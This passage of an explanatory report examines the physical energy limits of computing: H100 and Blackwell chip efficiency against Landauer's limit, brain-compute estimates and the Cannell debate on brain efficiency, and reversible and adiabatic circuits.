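The H100 is a good example because its details are public. At 16 bits, it uses 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, about 12 million times the minimum for 20 erasures. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collect the figures needed to break down this gap. (CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips.) The chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures and dividing by the chip's FLOPs per second gives 148,000 transistors per FLOP. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in any cycle, so one FLOP takes around 15,000 switches. This is 750 times the 20 erasures assumed, and each switch uses about 16,000 times Landauer's limit.

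Many of the extra switches happen outside the arithmetic circuits. A 16-bit multiplier alone needs only about 4,800 transistors. Other transistors fetch instructions, store intermediate numbers, handle other number formats and keep the circuits synchronized.

Reliability accounts for part of the energy per switch. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and the chance that thermal noise carries the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E/kT). A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time, and one n times as high would fail about once in 2^n tries. At 15,000 switches per FLOP, a 10^27 FLOP run includes 1.5 × 10^31 switches, and keeping the expected number of errors to one requires n ≈ 104. Reliable switching therefore takes about a hundred times Landauer's limit, or 3 × 10^-19 joules. The actual energy per switch is still about 160 times higher than that.

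Much of the remainder goes into charging wires. A transistor charges a wire to send a 1 and drains it to send a 0. Each full cycle turns CV² joules into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter. Even a wire 100 nanometers long, the typical spacing between transistors on an H100, uses 10^-17 joules per cycle at 0.7 volts, more than 3,000 times Landauer's limit. In a 2004 measurement, wires accounted for about half of a processor's switching energy. Ho and colleagues think the share has grown, because smaller transistors need less energy while a micrometer of wire still holds as much charge as before.

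The clock signal, which sets when all the circuits take their next step, adds to the energy used by the wiring. It must reach every part of the chip, and its wires charge and discharge in every cycle, while an ordinary wire changes in perhaps one cycle out of ten.

Moving data over longer distances takes much more energy. Ho and colleagues give estimates of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 for sending one bit across the chip, and about 5 for reading one bit from the main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation.

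This is practical because matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, uses each number many times. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices uses each entry in 4,096 products. The energy saved depends on how well a program keeps numbers close to the circuits that use them. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) tested several ways of predicting a program's energy use on a B200. A model that tracked where data was stored had about one eighth the error of one that assumed a fixed energy per FLOP. The first model also correctly predicted which of two versions of a program would run faster under a power cap in 93 cases out of 100, compared with 61 for a simpler model based on clock cycles.

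Chips also waste energy while idle. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compared the B200 with the B300, a newer chip with a higher power rating, on several image-recognition networks. On one of them, ConvNeXt-Base, the B300 drew only 36 percent of its rated power because it repeatedly sat idle between small programs. It processed images at less than a fifth of the B200's speed and used three times as much energy per image.

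About 40 percent of the power reaches the AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to ordinary processors, networks, voltage conversion and cooling.

### Epoch AI's model of silicon processors

How much of this waste could engineers remove without giving up silicon? Ho and colleagues, who worked on the question at Epoch AI, modeled the least energy that a conventional processor could use for one operation:

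E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy of switching transistors and the second is the energy of charging wires. The model assumes one wire per switch, a temperature of 300 K, and 4-bit arithmetic, since training can already use numbers that short. It gives each quantity a range instead of a single value.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Landauer's limit with a margin for reliability |
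| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a bare multiplier at the low end, one with control circuits at the high end |
| c, capacitance per meter of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | from a tenfold improvement to today's value |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | from experimental circuits to the industry's road map |

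The lower end for N comes from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. It needs about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle.

The lower end for voltage is a judgment about what is practical. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only four times as much current when on as when off. The error correction this would require would probably use up the energy saved.

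The model omits leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. With transistors from the early 2000s, when leakage was a serious worry, a chip the size of an H100 would lose 520 watts to leakage. In modern transistors the gate wraps around the channel and shuts it off much better, which reduces the loss to about a hundredth of a watt.

If every range is set to its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. To compare this with the H100, they converted it to 16-bit operations. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, because the simplest multiplier pairs every bit of one number with every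 bit of the other. They therefore divided by 16, which gave 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. Allowing for the spread, they estimated that efficiency could improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

This is a technological limit, and a chip that reached it would still use about 30,000 times Landauer's limit at 8 bits. It would complete a 10^27 FLOP run with about 240 megawatt-hours. Such chips could do about 10^35 FLOP at 16 bits with a year of the world's energy supply. Energy is still a small part of the cost of AI hardware. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost roughly $3,000. If chips keep getting cheaper and energy doesn't, the efficiency limit will eventually determine the minimum price of a FLOP.

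The estimate uses a model of digital chips that represent bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, use no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and turn the energy of nearly every switch into heat. Optical connections, computing inside the memory, and circuits that recover charge instead of draining it could all do better than the model allows.

Silicon could also fall well short of the estimate. The industry's 2022 road map projects no drop in wire capacitance over 15 years. For 2037, it projects 0.6 volts and a transistor spacing of 38 nanometers, down from 48. These are the least favorable values in the model's ranges. With them and 300 switches per operation, the model gives only 2.4 × 10^14 4-bit operations per joule, 27 times the B200's rating.

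Memory is a bigger omission. The model includes only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching a 4-bit number takes 20 picojoules, while the ideal chip would use 0.0002 picojoules per operation. The chip would have to use each number about 94,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetch. A 200-fold improvement therefore needs either memory access that uses much less energy or much more reuse of data, as well as better transistors.

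### The chips of 2025 and 2026

Newer chips have used up little of the predicted room for improvement. From the H100 to the B200, rated efficiency at 16 bits rose from 1.4 × 10^12 to 2.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, a gain of 60 percent in a little over two years. The best chips had previously doubled their efficiency every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Meta's MTIA, the best chip of 2024 in this format, had already reached 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so the B200 was only slightly more efficient.

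Performance has improved faster for shorter number formats. The B300, released in August 2025, does about 1.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second at 1,400 watts, or 1.1 × 10^13 per joule, but at 16 bits it is slightly less efficient than the B200. Nvidia's Rubin chips continue this trend. Nesov says in the backslashN thread that they process 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones; the ratio was two in older chips.

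By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the B200's energy efficiency could therefore still improve 130-fold at 16 bits, 260-fold at 8 bits and 520-fold at 4 bits. The gap widens at lower precision because halving the number of bits cuts the energy to a quarter in their model, but only to half on the B200. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, closing these gaps would take between 14 and 19 years.

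Measured efficiency is well below the ratings. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* reports 5.68 images per joule on the B300 for ViT-Large, a large image-recognition network that kept the chip at full power. One pass through that network takes about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the chip did about 7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, less than half its 16-bit rating. On ResNet-50, a smaller and older network, the same conversion gives only about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. Programmers could recover some of this loss without new hardware, for example by launching many small programs as a single batch so that the chip doesn't idle between them.

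### Running the computer colder

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 K could erase a bit while releasing a hundredth of the heat it must release at 300 K. Cooling a computer is not an easy way to save energy, however, because its surroundings on Earth are at about 300 K, and moving heat from a cold place to a warm one takes work.

Tkachenko calculates how much. Suppose the computer runs at a temperature T* and releases heat E, and a refrigerator uses work W to pump that heat out to surroundings at temperature T. The computer loses entropy E/T*, and the surroundings gain (W + E)/T. Since total entropy cannot fall,

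(W + E)/T ≥ E/T*, and so W + E ≥ E × T/T*

The left side of the last inequality is the total energy used. Cooling the computer reduces the minimum E in proportion to T*, but increases T/T* by the same factor. At 3 K, the computer itself could do the 10^27 FLOP run with 0.08 kWh, but even a perfect refrigerator would need another 7.92 kWh, for the same total of 8 kWh.

Cooling cannot save energy overall for a machine already at Landauer's limit, but real chips are millions of times above it, and cooling can reduce their other losses. Cold transistors leak less and switch more sharply, so they can work at a lower voltage. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, a perfect refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to remove each joule of heat, so the chip must cut its own consumption by a factor of more than 3.9 to save energy overall. Halving the supply voltage would cut it by a factor of four, a slight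 net saving. Real refrigerators use at least twice the ideal amount of work, so with one of them the same change would increase total energy use.

In deep space the surroundings are at 2.7 K, and a joule could erase about 110 times as many bits as on Earth. But cold surfaces radiate heat very slowly. At 3 K, a computer would need a radiator of about 600,000 square meters to shed one watt of heat.

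## The human brain as a learner on 20 watts

The human brain learns languages, trades and sciences on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip draws 700 watts. It does this with slow parts. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal each other with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fiber, the axon, at up to 100 meters per second, about a million times slower than a signal in a chip's wires. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, an arriving spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect changes with experience, so synapses are roughly analogous to the parameters of a language model.

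### From 20 watts to a cap on erasures

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. One of his approaches, the limit method, starts from energy. At body temperature, 310 K, erasing a bit releases at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most

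(20 J/s) ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21 J per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

This is generous, since perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep and not to signaling.

Converting erased bits to FLOP requires assuming how many bits each FLOP erases. If each erased one bit, a computer with the brain's power and temperature could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. If it worked on 8-bit numbers and erased 8 bits per operation, it could do 9 × 10^20. An ordinary digital circuit erases about 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the figure to about 10^19.

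None of these figures strictly limits how many FLOP it would take to imitate the brain, because a process that erases few bits can still take many FLOP to reproduce. For example, finding the two prime factors of a number need not erase any bits, since the number and its factors determine each other, but a digital computer needs a great many FLOP to find them.

Carlsmith thinks the bound probably holds anyway, mainly because the brain's parts release so much heat. A typical spike in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT. One molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT, and 20 watts is enough for at most 2 × 10^20 such molecules per second. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, was confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the useful work of one FLOP, which would cap the requirement at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Carlsmith points out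 that these arguments depend much more on biology than on Landauer's limit. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second at under 10 percent.

### Counting synapses

A more direct estimate counts the spikes that synapses receive. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. A simple model uses one FLOP per spike, and 100 would cover more detailed chemistry and some models of learning. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough.

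| Basis | FLOP per second | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | FLOP in a billion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, low end | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 10^22 |
| Synapses, middle | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 10^24 |
| Synapses, high end | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 10^26 |
| Landauer's limit, 512 bits per FLOP | 10^19 | 5 × 10^17 | 10^28 |
| Landauer's limit, 1 bit per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^30 |

Nvidia's B200 has a rated peak of 4.5 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule. The brain is 11 times as efficient as the chip on the middle estimate and about 1,100 times as efficient on the high one. On the low estimate, the chip is 9 times as efficient as the brain.

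These are also estimates of how much computing it would take to imitate the brain, not how much the brain does, a point made in a comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). The two can differ widely. Carlsmith applied the same kind of counting to Nvidia's V100, an older chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors and a billion clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked and assumed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which is 200,000 times the 10^14 it actually performs.

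A rough estimate based on artificial vision gives similar numbers. Carlsmith started with an image-recognition network that needs 10^10 FLOP per second to classify ten pictures a second. He multiplied that compute by 100 because human vision is more robust, and assumed that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex. Scaling this to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith acknowledges that he made up both the factor of 100 and the 1 percent.

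### What a lifetime of learning takes

At the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and 20 watts, a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP and uses 5,600 kilowatt-hours of energy in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 times as many. If the training site ran at its full capacity of 27 megawatts for 72 days, it would have used 47 gigawatt-hours, more than 8,000 times as much energy as the brain. On these figures, the brain performs about 200 times as many operations per joule as Meta's installation did.

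Learners also differ in how much they gain from each operation. Chinchilla's training took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of the lifetime figure, and produced a model that fell far short of an educated adult. Part of the reason may be that the two learned from different data. The engineer Jacob Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words. By the 6ND rule, Llama 3.1 trained on 16 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many words. But words are a small part of what people learn from. Cannell estimates the compressed input from all the senses at about a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits in a billion seconds, which is roughly 10,000 times the information in those 10 billion words. People also start with wiring shaped by evolution, which the lifetime figure leaves out.

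Board games allow a fairer comparison because the person and the program get the same input. Cannell estimates that a professional plays about 40,000 games of Go in ten years, and that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached champion level after the same number. His figure for AlphaZero appears to be too low by a factor of 100. He says it trained on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which he totals as 4 million positions, but the product is 400 million. By his own conversion, that is 4 million games, or 100 times as many as the professional plays in ten years. In 2023, Cannell wrote that the program had trained on far more games than any human expert plays.

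So people still seem to learn more from each game than these programs did. We can't tell from this whether people learn more per operation, since nobody knows how much of the brain's activity goes into a game of Go.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that AI could become vastly superhuman very suddenly, wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Cannell's main argument, a reply to this claim, is that nothing useful can run at the Landauer limit, and that under a realistic minimum the brain could not use much less energy per operation than it does.

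Cannell begins with the energy a switch needs to be reliable. If the energy barrier is only kT ln 2 (Landauer's limit), thermal noise flips a bit half the time, so a reliable switch needs a much higher barrier. At room temperature, a barrier of 1 electronvolt fails about once in 6 × 10^16 tries. He takes 1 electronvolt, about 50 times Landauer's limit, as the energy of a reliable switch.

He then turns to wiring, which fills most of the volume of both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. Passing a bit from tile to tile releases the energy of one reliable bit each time, or about 10^-19 joules per nanometer, which is 100 femtojoules per millimeter. He allows for as little as a tenth of that at low voltage with complex error correction. Real chip wires use roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules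 per bit per millimeter, so they fall within his range. The brain has about 10^18 nanometers of wiring, carrying perhaps 10 bits per second, so

10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^-19 J per bit per nm = 1 W

Synapses add a similar amount. In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight using a flow of charged particles instead of digital bits. The random variation in a flow of N particles grows as the square root of N, so the flow can reliably represent about √N different strengths. Eight bits of precision means 256 strengths, which takes about 256² ≈ 65,000 particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second use 0.1 to 1 watt. The particle count roughly matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane when a real synapse operates.

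Wiring and synapses together need up to 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10. He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible conventional device of its size.

The result depends heavily on the assumed precision, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in one brain region. At 5 bits a multiplication needs 1,000 particles, and the energy for synapses falls 64-fold. He expects the most precise synapses to dominate the average.

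In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues that an AI could not quickly become a million times more energy-efficient than the brain by redesigning its own hardware. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability.) If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10^-13 joules. A machine a million times more efficient would have 10^-19 joules per operation, which is less than he thinks one reliable switch needs, let alone a multiplication. To become much more capable, the AI would need more chips, which take months or years to manufacture, or better software. Cannell doubts that software can be improved by many orders of magnitude either, because evolution and AI researchers have both arrived at neural networks, but he calls this part of his argument softer.

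### Must a reliable bit cost more?

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that Cannell confuses the energy that holds a bit with the energy lost in erasing it. A high barrier protects a bit, but a machine can lower the barrier before an erasure and recover most of the energy. In the Lyon experiment with the glass bead, the barrier was more than 8 kT high while it held the bit, over 11 times Landauer's limit, but a slow erasure released only about twice the limit as heat.

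Cannell answered that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes practically forever or fails half the time. He is right about time, since the bead needed ten seconds, but wrong about failure. The full kT ln 2 is the minimum energy for a reset that always works. A reset that fails half the time leaves the cell as random as it was before, so it erases nothing and requires no minimum energy.

DaemonicSigil also denies that a multiplication must involve tens of thousands of particles. A digital multiplication loses at most the 16 bits of its two inputs, which dissipates 0.32 electronvolts, roughly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. But a circuit could only get that low if it erased nothing in the intermediate steps. Cannell counts about 10,000 switches in a conventional 8-bit multiplier, joined by about 100,000 of his wire tiles, so if he is right about wires, going digital saves no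 energy.

### Is there a minimum energy for a wire?

According to DaemonicSigil, thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using more energy, and the energy that set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Light in a fiber and current in a superconductor come close to this ideal.

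In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes applied the point to ordinary metal wires. A chip sends a bit by raising or lowering the voltage of a whole wire. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimeter long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the rest of the wire rises at almost the same time. Neighboring stretches never hold different bits, so no states merge and Landauer's argument doesn't apply to them.

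Byrnes attributes the actual losses to a mismatch of voltages. A wire needs about 0.7 millivolts for its signal to stand out from thermal noise, but an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Designers use the higher voltage for both. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about (500/0.7)² ≈ 500,000 times more energy than necessary. His formula gives about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimeter for a conventional chip, which is the low end of Cannell's range of 10 to 100. Byrnes therefore regards the match between Cannell's tiles and real chips as a coincidence.

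Thicker wires confirm that the tile figure is not a law. Suppose an engineer feeds one watt at 5 gigahertz into 100 meters of good coaxial cable, which loses 0.91 watts. With only thermal noise at the far end, Shannon's formula allows 160 billion bits per second. The loss is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, well over a hundred times below Cannell's range. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain.

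Cannell had made an exception for light and superconductors from the start. In his replies to both critics, he also agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" and regretted using the word "fundamental" for his wire figure. He still argues that a wire can save energy only by being bigger, slower or more exotic. As evidence, he points out that the thinnest axons use about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometer. Axons with an insulating sheath use about a twentieth of that, close to the figure for the more efficient copper wires on chips, despite the completely different materials.

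That is reasonable evidence of a practical barrier, though a comment under Byrnes's post weakens the theory behind it. According to the comment, the tile model comes from work on the smallest possible processors, where energy is used to copy each switch's output to about four other switches, not to carry a signal along a wire. Living cells do have a minimum energy for sending a bit by particular kinds of signaling. Physics Magazine describes how the physicists Bryant and Machta derived it for signals sent within a cell by electric charge, diffusing molecules or sound. Each minimum depends on the distance and on how fast the signal oscillates.

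### What follows if each side is right

If Cannell is right that an 8-bit operation can never use much less than 10^-15 joules, conventional chips could still become about 220 times more energy-efficient, since the B200 uses 2.2 × 10^-13 joules. Ho and colleagues' model of silicon processors, which is based on transistors and wires and makes no reference to the brain, allows a 260-fold improvement at the same precision. Under the 1/6 power law, 220 times as much training compute for the same energy would cut a model's reducible loss by a factor of about 2.5.

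If the critics are right, physics permits far greater efficiency, but engineers don't know how to achieve it. Wires running on a thousandth of the voltage would need switches that respond to such a low voltage, or billions of microscopic voltage converters. Laboratories have built prototypes of some of these devices, but Byrnes isn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial ones. Better wires alone would not be enough. If wires account for 90 percent of a chip's energy use, wires that used no energy would make the whole chip only ten times more efficient. For a millionfold gain, almost every part would have to improve by about that much. A gain of that size would cut reducible loss by a factor of ten.

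The two sides predict much the same thing for the next few chip generations. They disagree about what an AI far better than today's engineers could eventually build, and Cannell's calculation can't settle that disagreement because it assumes conventional devices.

His forecast also assumed a limited supply of chips, which is already outdated. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, able to perform about 10^26 FLOP in a day. Colossus 2 alone can now perform that many in a day at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak.

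### Is brain size at a metabolic limit?

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers has claimed that the human brain is as large as our metabolism allows, as part of a wider argument that physical constraints will hold AI back. There is good evidence that energy has constrained brain size. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses around 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found in 2014 that this share peaks at about two thirds around the age of five, when the body is growing unusually slowly.

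Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ape with a human-sized brain and body would have to feed for more than nine hours a day on raw food. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and the hours available for eating limit how much energy an ape can take in. Gorillas have bigger bodies than ours and brains a third of the size, which fits the idea that a primate on that diet can sustain a large body or a large brain but not both.

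The same calculation shows that the limit can change. The two researchers think our ancestors got past it by cooking, which gets more energy out of food in less time. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees do, after allowing for body size. The brain's 20 watts comes to 413 kilocalories a day, so the increase would supply nearly all the energy it needs. Larger animals can also support more neurons. By Cannell's figures, long-finned pilot whales have 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the region most involved in reasoning, and humans have about 20 billion.

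Factors besides energy may also have limited the human brain. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a longer childhood delays reproduction. The evidence supports a metabolic limit on our ancestors' brains, but it does not show that a brain with twice the energy would learn no better.

Data centers have no such limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost about 5 cents a day. A comment in the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) considers an AI server that matches a person but draws 1,000 times as much power as a brain. Its electricity would cost $2 an hour, less than most human labor costs in rich countries. Colossus 2 draws nearly a gigawatt, about as much as 50 million brains. At 40 percent of its peak performance, it performs 10^24 FLOP, the middle estimate for a human lifetime, every 14 minutes.

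## Reversible and thermodynamic computers

In the 1960s Landauer considered a computer that would avoid his limit by erasing nothing and keeping a record of everything an ordinary computer overwrites. He concluded that this only postpones the problem, because the record eventually fills the memory, and erasing it releases all the heat the machine had not yet released.

### Bennett's construction

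In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed how to clear the record without erasing it. His machine first runs the program and records each instruction it carries out on a blank tape. It then copies the answer onto another blank tape, which destroys no information. Finally, it runs the program backward, using the record to undo each step and clearing each entry as it goes, until only the input and the answer remain.

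The program and its input completely determine Bennett's record, so clearing the record in the last stage merges no states and is not an erasure in Landauer's sense. The computer usually has to keep the input, because different inputs can lead to the same answer.

Undoing the work roughly doubles the number of steps. Memory is the bigger problem, since the record needs an entry for every step. Bennett therefore suggested dividing a long program into segments. After each one, the machine saves a checkpoint (a full copy of its working memory) and clears the detailed record so the next segment can reuse the space. Later it removes the old checkpoints by recomputing and undoing them.

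In 1989 he extended this to several levels. At each level the machine computes k blocks in a row and then undoes all but the last, which takes 2k − 1 block runs. Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, gives the general cost: with n levels, a program of k^n segments takes (2k − 1)^n segment runs and n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For a program of 1,024 segments, the options include these:

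| Blocks per level, k | Levels, n | Checkpoints | Segment runs | Runs per original segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 |
| 32 | 2 | 63 | 3,969 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 59,049 | 58 |

According to *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017), Li and Vitányi proved in 1996 that no strategy of this kind uses less memory than the version with two blocks per level. Nobody has found a general method that keeps both time and memory roughly proportional to those of the original program.

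A machine can also save memory by erasing a few checkpoints outright, which looks worthwhile for machine learning. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about a million updates. Suppose a machine computed each update reversibly, undid the intermediate work, and then erased the old parameters, which occupy 6.5 × 10^12 bits. At Landauer's limit, all those erasures together would release 0.02 joules of heat. Discarding the intermediate results in the usual way, at 20 bits per FLOP, would release at least 2 million joules.

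The intermediate results are the hard part. One update takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and recording 20 bits for each operation would fill 100 million terabytes, so the machine would have to compute and undo the update in many small pieces.

### Charging wires slowly

Reversible logic does not save energy by itself, because most of a chip's heat comes from charging and draining wires. An ordinary chip charges a wire of capacitance C by connecting it abruptly to the full supply voltage V, which turns ½CV² of energy into heat.

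An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire is always close to it. If the ramp takes a time T, the current is CV/T. Heat is the current squared times the resistance R times the duration:

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

Doubling the time halves the heat. The supply then lowers its voltage just as gradually and takes the charge back.

Abruptly charging a five-micrometer wire with a capacitance of 10^-15 farads to 0.7 volts, through a transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms, releases 2.5 × 10^-16 joules. Charging it slowly releases less, but the transistor leaks current throughout. The estimate of a hundredth of a watt of leakage for a chip with 80 billion modern transistors is equivalent to about 10^-13 watts per transistor.

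| Ramp time | Heat from charging | Heat from leakage | Saving over abrupt charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 4.9 × 10^-18 J | 10^-22 J | 50-fold |
| 10 nanoseconds | 4.9 × 10^-19 J | 10^-21 J | 500-fold |
| 200 nanoseconds | 2.5 × 10^-20 J | 2 × 10^-20 J | 5,400-fold |
| 1 microsecond | 4.9 × 10^-21 J | 10^-19 J | 2,300-fold |

The best ramp time is therefore about 200 nanoseconds, and slower ramps waste energy. Even at the best ramp time, the wire releases about 15 times Landauer's limit. The example also assumes a power supply that recovers charge perfectly. A supply that lost a tenth of the energy passing through it in each cycle would limit the saving to about tenfold, however good the logic was.

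*Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (Frank, Brocato and colleagues, 2020) lists the rules that a fully adiabatic circuit must follow. The circuit must never switch a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule releases a burst of heat that ramping the voltage more slowly does not reduce.

Slow charging needs reversible logic. To drain a wire slowly, the supply has to start at the wire's voltage, which depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. The circuit must therefore still contain the information that determined that bit.

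The design that Frank and colleagues propose follows all the rules, and running it more slowly can reduce every loss except leakage. But it needs four wires for each bit and eight staggered power supplies. Each clock cycle lasts eight ramps, so with 200-nanosecond ramps, a cycle would take 1.6 microseconds, about 3,000 times as long as on an H100.

Bennett found the same relation between speed and heat in a computer made of molecules, which thermal motion jostles back and forth between one logical state and the next. With no push forward, the machine wanders at random and needs about 10^12 moves to get through a program of a million steps. If each forward step releases a small energy ε, less than kT, the machine drifts forward at a fraction ε/kT of its top speed. His example from nature was RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA. He estimated that the machinery of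 the genetic code releases 5 to 50 kT per step. It could in theory release much less, but cells need it to run near top speed.

### What built chips have measured

Engineers at MIT built reversible chips in the 1990s, but they did not save energy in practice. The best measured energy saving for an adiabatic circuit seems to be about fivefold, for a family of 0.13-micrometer logic circuits by Amirante and colleagues. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) reports this result and adds that simulations of another design had predicted a tenfold saving.

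Vaire Computing, a London start-up where Frank now works, tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the company's own "recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. In *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, Vaire defines this factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. By that definition, the adder recovered 29 percent of its energy and the capacitors recovered 44 percent. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

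These factors are relative to the same kind of circuit with an abrupt supply, and a well-optimized ordinary adder might do better than that baseline. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the power supply and deliberately kept the logic simple. A second chip was to aim for competitive speed, power and area. Vaire's list of news articles, which runs to September 2026, includes no results from that chip. The company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples, which also mentions theoretical estimates of savings up to 4,000-fold.

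Simulations of modern transistors suggest why the savings so far are small. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) models an adiabatic design that breaks some of Frank's rules to stay simple. The design used up to about five times less energy than ordinary logic, with the largest savings at lower clock speeds. Much of the remaining loss occurred because the transistor that returns charge to the supply shuts off once the voltage falls below a threshold, leaving the last of the charge unrecovered.

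Adiabatic gates of this kind also charge and drain one of their outputs in every cycle, even when the data hasn't changed. An adiabatic gate must therefore produce about a tenth as much heat per switch to match the total heat of an ordinary gate that switches in one cycle out of ten.

### Computing with thermal noise

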